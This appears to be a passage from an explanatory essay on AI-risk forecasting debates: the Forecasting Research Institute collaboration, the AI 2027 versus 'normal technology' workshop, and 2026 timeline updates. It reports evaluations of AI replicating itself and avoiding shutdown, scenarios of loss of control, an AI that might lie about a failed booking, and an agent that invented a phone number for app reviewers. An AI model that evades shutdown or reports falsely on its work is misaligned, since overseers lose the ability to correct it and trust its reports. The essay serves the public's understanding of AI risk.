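For Yael, the divergence between the new forecast and the old one is 0.0066 if evaluators find the abilities and 0.0016 if they don't. The value of information is therefore 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. This number is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the most that any answer could be worth to Yael, the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Yael puts the probability of catastrophe at 22.9%, which makes that maximum about 0.234, and the METR question is worth 1.35% of it. Blake's forecast would hardly change either way, so the question is worth thousands of times less to Blake.

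To find the value of discrimination, the researchers combined the odds for 31.5% and 15% into a shared probability of 22.2%. The expected disagreement is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. This is 0.026 less than the current 0.493, a reduction of 5.35%. The researchers translated that into about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between Yael and Blake. (Averaging the gaps in percentage points directly gives a slightly smaller reduction, of about 1.0.)

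If evaluators found the abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely would. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried. The groups as a whole show a similar pattern. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found the abilities, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

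### Why the best question would close so little of the gap

Probability theory limits how large a reduction any question can achieve, so a figure of about 5% does not necessarily mean the questions were poor, though Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better ones may exist. Someone's present forecast must equal the average of their forecasts after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the chance they give each answer. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore cannot also think there is a 20% chance of moving up to 1%, because that alone would require a present forecast of at least 0.2%.

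The same rule means that a question does little to narrow the gap between two people who agree about its likely answer. If Blake had given the METR finding the same 31.5% chance as Yael, the expected gap between them would have stayed at 22.7 percentage points. The narrowing in percentage points comes entirely from Blake giving the finding a lower chance. A question about 2030 can narrow the gap between two people only to the extent that they expect different things by 2030, or that the answer would reverse which of them gives the higher forecast.

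Two other reasons are less mathematical. The 70 years after 2030 leave plenty of time for things to go well or badly. The project also measured the effect of each question separately, and several surprises could change people's minds much more than one.

The measures are also new, so there is no other debate to compare the 5% with. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each person's own best question gave the median concerned participant 5.3% of the maximum possible information and the median sceptic 9.5%. So most participants could expect to learn something by 2030, but from different questions.

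### What each side wanted to know

The table shows median forecasts for six of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they are not always exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned, sceptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe: if it happens, if not | Sceptical forecast of catastrophe: if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
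| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
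| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |

Most of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment. The group already expected AI to become powerful, so they mainly wanted to know whether anyone would learn to control it. A theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accepted would cut their median forecast to 2%, but it would leave the sceptics' median at 0.1%.

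The sceptics cared more about weapons and about AI visibly misbehaving. Many of them thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is difficult, so better ways of killing people would have worried them. They also doubted that AI would seek power by default. They would have taken notice if developers had to shut down a system for seeking power, or if an AI deliberately swung an election on its own initiative.

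Some popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. The data published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* include the example of a sceptic called Eve, who gave a 15% chance of a yes to a question about AI's role in major cyberattacks and deaths from security breaches. The question had no value for Eve because Eve's forecast of catastrophe was 3% and a yes would not change it.

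Progress in AI's abilities was also a weak crux, as the mathematics question shows. The sceptics' probability that AI would solve one of the listed problems, which included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, was twice the concerned group's. An OpenAI system met this criterion by solving a Millennium Prize problem, and the company published the solution in September 2026. According to the participants' 2023 forecasts, this should have moved the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12% and made the median concerned participant slightly *less* worried. Those were ten-minute forecasts, and people may react differently to the real event. But the sceptics' low forecasts were not based on believing that AI would never do anything so impressive.

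Neither group was more optimistic about AI's abilities on every question. The concerned group thought it more likely that an AI would assemble a complicated model car, and that an AI would write and release better AI software without permission. The groups gave similar chances that AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs, at 65% for the concerned and 70% for the sceptics.

The answers to some questions would widen the disagreement. Riley, who was concerned, initially put the risk at 30%, while Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, Riley would drop to 15%, and otherwise would rise to nearly 34%. Claire's estimate would not change in either case. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the disagreement was expected to grow by about a tenth.

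### The METR question in 2026

The METR question remains open until the end of 2030. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Systems can now do longer tasks, which should help them make plans and acquire resources, but two concerned participants thought that avoiding shutdown would be much harder. Zoe pointed out that a model running on rented computers leaves records people can use to trace its copies. It would have to break into other machines to escape.

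People may still disagree about the answer in 2030. The abilities must be "effective" by the evaluator's own standards, and a test that closely imitates the real world is enough. Blake thought the question was more about whether testers could push a model into behaviour they judged worrying than about whether AI would misbehave. Eve suspected that safety organisations would have strong incentives to find the abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought that one version of the criteria would be much harder to meet for models that need specialised hardware, since meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

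People can also accept a clear answer from METR that the event happened and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Kim, a sceptic, would have raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from 0.02% to 5% if AI could copy itself, because a hidden AI "virus" would be so hard to remove. Ume, who was concerned, would have gone from 60% down to 3%, because a dangerous system would be foolish to reveal such abilities in a test, so Ume thought one that did reveal them was probably on humanity's side.

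The problem may also make the two sides look further apart than they are. When asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned person may picture one that fights off governments, while a sceptic may picture a program that meets the criteria on a technicality. If they saw the same event, they might react the same way. More precise criteria would help, though Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that better criteria would remove the problem completely.

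### Powerful AI by 2100, and the next thousand years

The researchers also considered whether the groups' longer-term expectations differed. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with a panel of economists to judge whether it had arrived. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

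These sceptics made almost the same projection as the concerned group, but the two groups disagreed about how dangerous powerful AI would be and how soon it would surpass people at everything else. This is the study's strongest evidence that arguments about AI risk do not simply divide people who look at present systems from people who look at future ones.

Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median estimate was 2045 among the concerned forecasters and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

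Sceptics had several reasons for expecting centuries to pass between powerful AI and AI in charge. The remaining 5% of work might include many important tasks that still need people, just as the last few problems with self-driving cars had proved very hard to solve. Robots might also develop much more slowly than software. Some sceptics thought AI would run out of useful training data, or would remain a tool like the internet. The median sceptic also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put this at 4%.

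Some sceptics did use present systems to support these views. Eve argued that language models are only models of language, and Gus thought that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs to get beyond pattern matching. Both relied on the premise that current methods have a ceiling, which gave a reason to think that today's limits would last. Concerned participants replied that extending and combining existing methods might be enough, and that AI as capable as people would then speed up its own development.

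The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of disasters over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and average well-being below four out of ten. (In 2020–2022 the typical country scored about 5.7 when people rated their own lives.) The table shows the median forecast of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these disasters.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
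|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the study's headline figures of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, which shows how rough these numbers are. (Medians do not have to add up.)

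Both groups thought there was a substantial probability that AI would go badly wrong, but the concerned group thought it would happen this century if it happened at all. Some of their disagreement was therefore about timing. A sceptic who expects serious trouble in 2300 might reasonably leave most of the preparation to later generations, while someone who expects it in 2045 can't.

Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but the concerned group gave a 12% chance that it would deliberately cause human extinction by then, while the sceptics gave about 0.02%. The groups also differed greatly on a disaster that some people would survive, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

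The concerned participants expected AI to change the world much more than the sceptics did, for better or worse. They gave a 38% chance to a very good outcome by 2100, with powerful AI in use and typical well-being above eight out of ten, compared with 13.5% from the sceptics. The sceptics put more weight on a future in which powerful AI arrived and life stayed roughly within its present range.

The labels "concerned" and "sceptical" can mislead, because two people can disagree greatly about how likely a catastrophe is and still want the same response to the risk. Gus, a sceptic, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another sceptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

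### Default success and default failure

Rosenberg and colleagues thought that much of the remaining disagreement came from views about the world that had little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a few decades. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that people could go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, and they pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

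Teshi, a concerned participant, described the difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". Sceptics started from survival and listed what would have to go wrong. If extinction needs four separate things to happen, each with a 25% chance given the ones before it, its probability is about 0.4%. Concerned participants started from disaster and listed what would have to go right. If survival needs three things, each with a 90% chance, the probability of disaster is 27%. (These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' forecasts.) Both sides can do the arithmetic correctly and sound reasonable at every step. When the sceptics summarised the other side's case, they left out this argument about survival, which suggests that it may have been the hardest for them to see.

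The groups also trusted different people. Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. This was probably more than simple deference, because when someone whose reasoning you respect changes their mind, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But Gus did not see why alignment researchers' future opinions should count when their present arguments had failed to persuade.

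The sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system before they worried much about it, and gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Melanie Mitchell had made a similar demand in the Munk Debate. So the sceptics treated present systems as evidence about future ones. A sceptic can understand that the other side means future systems and still not be convinced until a present system behaves dangerously.

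Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed how much weight a long argument deserves. One objected to calling the forecasters' difference on this point a difference in worldview. If concerned people trust multi-step arguments only when they are about AI, they may just be making an exception for an idea they like. The study can't test this, because participants discussed only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether the same people would differ in the same way about another subject. Until someone finds out, "worldview" is mostly a name for the disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

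Another reader thought the difference came from the positions people had to defend. Nobody has built superhuman AI, so a sceptic can point to history. Someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and that explanation is bound to have several steps. A critic agreed but thought this was no excuse, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. In the critic's view, if such an argument barely changes the minds of intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. The critic added that concerned people have more to lose by changing their minds, because their work would no longer be among the most important in history.

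This is a serious argument, but it depends on how far the superforecasters' record applies to AI. In the tournament from which the sceptics came, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. So the superforecasters' general skill does not seem to have helped them much with AI. But the experts' greater accuracy on benchmarks may not extend to predicting extinction.

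The critic's suspicion of long arguments also applies to the sceptics. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2100 and expects humans to stay in control until 2450 needs a theory about what will happen in between, and history contains no example of such a period either.

### Small groups and untested forecasts

Each group had only 11 people, so Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much the results depended on who took part. They repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the existing participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many of the remaining questions was mostly noise.

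The groups also differed in profession. All the concerned participants were specialists of some kind, while nine of the 11 sceptics were general forecasters. The sceptics' preference for historical patterns over theory may therefore be typical of superforecasters rather than of sceptics in general. Yann LeCun is a sceptic with a detailed theory of how to build safe AI, and a group of people like him might have argued very differently.

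The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much people disagree in general. At the start, every sceptic put the chance of a catastrophe at 3% or less, and every concerned participant put it at 4% or more. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys asked a different question, but someone with that forecast would have been near the low end of the concerned group.

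Open Philanthropy's role is another reason for caution. It funded the project, recommended concerned participants and suggested the sceptics' reading. Its researchers would also have judged the answers to several of the questions, including whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The sceptics had extra reading and question sessions about the case for concern, so the project tested whether sceptics could be persuaded more thoroughly than it tested whether concerned participants could be. But the sceptics hardly changed their minds despite this extra material, which makes the main result harder to attribute to the funder's influence.

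A more basic doubt is whether anyone can make forecasts like these, since most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability may be the wrong tool. If you know only that one side of a die has a star, two have none, and the other three might, the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. A single number would hide that range. Two people who give 0.12% and 20% may be about equally ignorant and have made different assumptions about what they don't know.

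Conditional forecasts are harder still, because people have to predict their own reactions. The researchers discarded 13 of 647 sets of answers, six because they were mathematically impossible and seven because they were implausibly extreme. Some of the remaining answers changed when people had more time to think. One question described two disasters caused by AI within three years, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When the participants had about an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than their estimate if the disasters did not happen.

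The concerned participants also seem to have misjudged what would change their minds. Many said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. Yet during the eight weeks, three of them lowered their forecasts because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously.

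## Rival authors look for a near-term disagreement

Those forecasters mostly argued about the rest of the century. In July 2025, people behind the two most widely discussed accounts of AI's future looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years but couldn't find one.

### Two accounts from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the team's forecasts into a narrative. The team aimed for accuracy and drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story's 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) perform impressively in demonstrations but bungle real jobs. In early 2027, AI as capable as human experts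 takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year, according to the summary on the AI 2027 website.

The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for strong AGI, but put most of the probability on later years. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028, and two other members, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, both had a median of 2031.

Twelve days later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt, a process known as diffusion. There is a limit to how fast each step can happen, so fast progress in research doesn't transform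 an economy by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend a growing share of their working time supervising it. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a projection, though it can look like the familiar argument from present systems. They wrote that "AI is normal technology" was a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. No test of a 2025 model could establish their predictions. They expect transformative effects to take decades, and they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They later added that people would outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

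They also expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that these new readers might have misunderstood it. A disappointing model doesn't support their view, and they wrote that "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" shouldn't count against it.

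The two sides agree about present AI but disagree about the premises that link it to future AI. *AI 2027* assumes that research is the main limit on AI progress and that AI will soon be able to do the research. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that progress depends on what developers learn from real use, and that this learning can't go much faster than people and organisations can change.

Their view is hard to test because no breakthrough counts against it, but it can be tested. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and very fast diffusion would also be a problem for their view. They are less specific about dates. The *AI 2027* team has asked them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and considers the lack of an answer a flaw. They reply that such a scenario makes sense only within the other worldview, because people's choices could lead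 to radically different futures. But their forecast of "decades" does rule out some versions of 2035, and describing those versions would make the forecast easier to check.

### The workshop

CSET hosted the two-day workshop, and Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. Carlini then drafted an essay based on his conversations with both sides. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland revised it until they were satisfied, and Asterisk published it in November 2025. The essay lists eleven points of agreement.

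The first two points largely explain why the search failed. Both sides think AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect, for example, that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will hold up the rest, so progress will accelerate but not dramatically. Both also think that strong AGI would be anything but normal if it arrived within the next decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Their forecasts are therefore similar until strong AGI is close. By November 2025 even the *AI 2027* team thought that was some years away. Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to 2030, Larsen's to 2033 and Lifland's to 2035.

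They agreed less than it seems, however. Everyone thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", and "probably not" can mean a 40% chance or a 2% chance. Suppose the fast account implies a 40% chance and the slow account 2% (the numbers are invented), and a reader thinks each account is equally likely to be right. The reader should become about 95% confident in the fast account if strong AGI arrives before 2029, but should drop only to about 38% if it doesn't.

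The workshop's aim was to find questions on which people strongly disagreed. That search would tend to miss a question like this one, where one side is nearly certain and the other is close to undecided, even though the answer could be very informative.

### Where the agreement stopped

Both sides expected AI to do extremely well on benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

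They expected much less of AI in everyday life. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London by accident, whereas an AI might get lost on the website, book nothing and then lie about it. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would probably fix such flaws within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer, and have since worked on a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

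On safety, both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how well safeguards other than alignment would work. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in September 2025 that controlling AI without solving alignment didn't even seem particularly hard. The *AI 2027* team thought these safeguards would help with weaker systems but fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

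The two sides agreed more easily on policy. Both wanted AI companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to check the companies' systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what was happening. They also agreed that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but they still want outsiders to know if it is happening.

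### Inside the laboratory or out in the world

The main remaining disagreement is about where the bottleneck is. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two AI systems. AlphaZero needed only three hours of training to become better at chess than any person in history, because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars date back about 20 years, and in 2025 they still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow, because each improvement needs trials on real roads. The question is whether most valuable work is more like chess or driving.

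Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more like driving. Much of what organisations know is secret or unwritten, so AI can't learn it from existing text. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. Tests in the laboratory can also mislead. A widely used sepsis-prediction tool seemed accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

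People who expect fast progress could reply that writing code suits training in the laboratory, and that an AI that became superhuman at it might pick up general skills that helped it learn everything else quickly. AI might also adapt itself to a workplace, whereas earlier technologies forced workplaces to adapt to them. If cautious companies held back, less cautious ones could overtake them, as Uber overtook taxi firms by ignoring taxi laws. Second Thoughts describes some of the arguments for fast progress as plausible but speculative, and says history supports the slow account.

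Two bottlenecks often get confused. The first is whether AI can take over AI research. The second is whether automated research can then produce AI that is excellent at everything else, without years of feedback from the world. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research soon and still doubt that the rest would follow. One reader of the joint essay asked about another intermediate case, in which AI does 60–70% of AI research tasks but people still have to supply the creative ideas. Research would speed up, but it might not keep accelerating on its own.

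Some of the argument has been misunderstanding. Alexander answered the prediction about forecasting elections by pointing out that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to give people the best possible forecasting ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor had meant trained teams of people using computers, and had explained that they don't think biology limits human ability. They also noticed that Alexander treated recursive self-improvement as a crux. They had barely mentioned it because they think it can't remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory. They decided not to reply point by point because they would probably have talked past him too.

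The two sides also disagree about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor think people greatly exaggerate how fast AI is spreading. In 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Revenue suggests faster adoption. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All of these figures can be right, because a fairly small group of programmers can spend a lot of money on AI while most people use it occasionally, so each side can choose the figures that suit its account.

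### What a test score is evidence of

Both sides also accept that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but they disagree about how much. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards recalling information, and they say the same about coding benchmarks. The *AI 2027* team agrees that the gap between scores and usefulness is important, but still treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

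Poor construct validity can also make a benchmark understate what an AI can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an agent may fail a benchmark for a trivial reason, such as meeting a CAPTCHA. They prefer to give an agent one long, realistic task, help it past irrelevant obstacles and study what it does. In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after forgetting where to find some credentials, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Writing the app cost $25 of the $1,000 total, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

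The same project then tested the first bottleneck directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the people who had written the papers to grade its answers. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't public. The graders had spent months on the same questions. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments.

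The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help. Its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On each project it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised its research design, it added caveats instead of changing it. It stopped with more than half its model budget unspent. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

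This is good evidence, but only about those agents on those questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead the study and had a stake in the result, although the team released much of its material for others to judge. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, says some experts thought that software with tighter controls on the agent would solve part of the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that tests like this used older models than the ones that produced most of the recent AI research results.

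Other measurements from late 2026 are also mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported that its agents could finish without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to AI development.

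### The joint predictions in December 2026

The shared forecast about benchmarks has held up well, ahead of schedule. By May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were describing a broad consensus that benchmarks were rapidly saturating, meaning scores were nearing the maximum. Several popular benchmarks already had successors, which were also approaching saturation.

The two sides also agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. They were wrong, because OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem came more than two years before that date. Solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics is a discovery in any ordinary sense. Someone could still object that mathematics isn't science, or that an AI isn't independent if people set it to work, and the joint essay had no resolution criteria to settle this.

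Everyone who signed the essay underestimated AI, including people who expected it to transform the world within a decade. A forecast can seem more credible when rivals agree on it, but these rivals agreed on one that was too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor can partly explain the result. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, so Narayanan and Kapoor would now expect fast progress in mathematics. Still, their interest in this distinction hadn't led them to predict the discovery in 2025.

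The expectations about errands, jobs and strong AGI are still unresolved. The rival authors no longer share the one about strong AGI, because the *AI 2027* team has changed its mind.

### How the *AI 2027* team graded itself

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they expressed actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace, so 50% means half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress had gone at about 65%. They revised this to about 75% in July, after more data had come in.

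The predictions varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the team had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, grew at 104% of the pace implied by the team's model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph the team had published, which contained an error.

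The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought these figures were a worse guide. They may have judged themselves too harshly on how much AI was speeding up software development. A member of the AI Futures Project later explained that their starting estimate was too high because, when they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a study that found AI slowing programmers down.

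In the scenario, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts from the start of 2027 to the end, or from about 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those times become about 2.7 and 4.2 years, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the jump would last from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought in February that the real dates would be later, because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

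These grades are a weak test of the larger dispute. The team chose the predictions, the categories and the scoring method, and scoring forecasts by pace gives partial credit for a miss. More importantly, the 2025 predictions cover the period before strong AGI, when both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology. The disputed part of the scenario starts only in 2027. A high grade shows that the team is good at forecasting technology over a year or so, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted. They had called Kokotajlo's technical predictions from 2021 "eerily accurate", but thought his predictions about social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

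### The near-term disagreement appears

The team's expectations have moved in both directions since it published the scenario. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

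| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in April came mostly from faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The team was still very uncertain, and Lifland gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between June 2027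 and October 2070.

The change in November was much larger, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months *ahead* of the scenario. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Each gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. They want the industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially.

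METR's estimate surprised the team, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. They responded by expecting everything sooner, and several simpler extrapolations pointed to a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But a failure this large is also a reason to trust the model's other predictions less, and the team had not worked out why it had failed.

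Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a stronger objection. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but came to think people were reacting to them too quickly. METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research, which bears on the first bottleneck. People who expect a long wait usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, and METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration.

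Narayanan and Kapoor have taken recursive self-improvement more seriously in 2026 without giving up their account. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that their framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern. He thought that even then, nothing a company achieved in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. On 10 November, the day the *AI 2027* team published its update, he and Kapoor announced a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes.

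If the workshop met again now, its participants would have a near-term disagreement to discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor do not put probabilities on their forecasts, but their expectations are very far from a 35% or greater chance that AI will outdo experts at almost everything within fourteen months.

### Two sets of measurements

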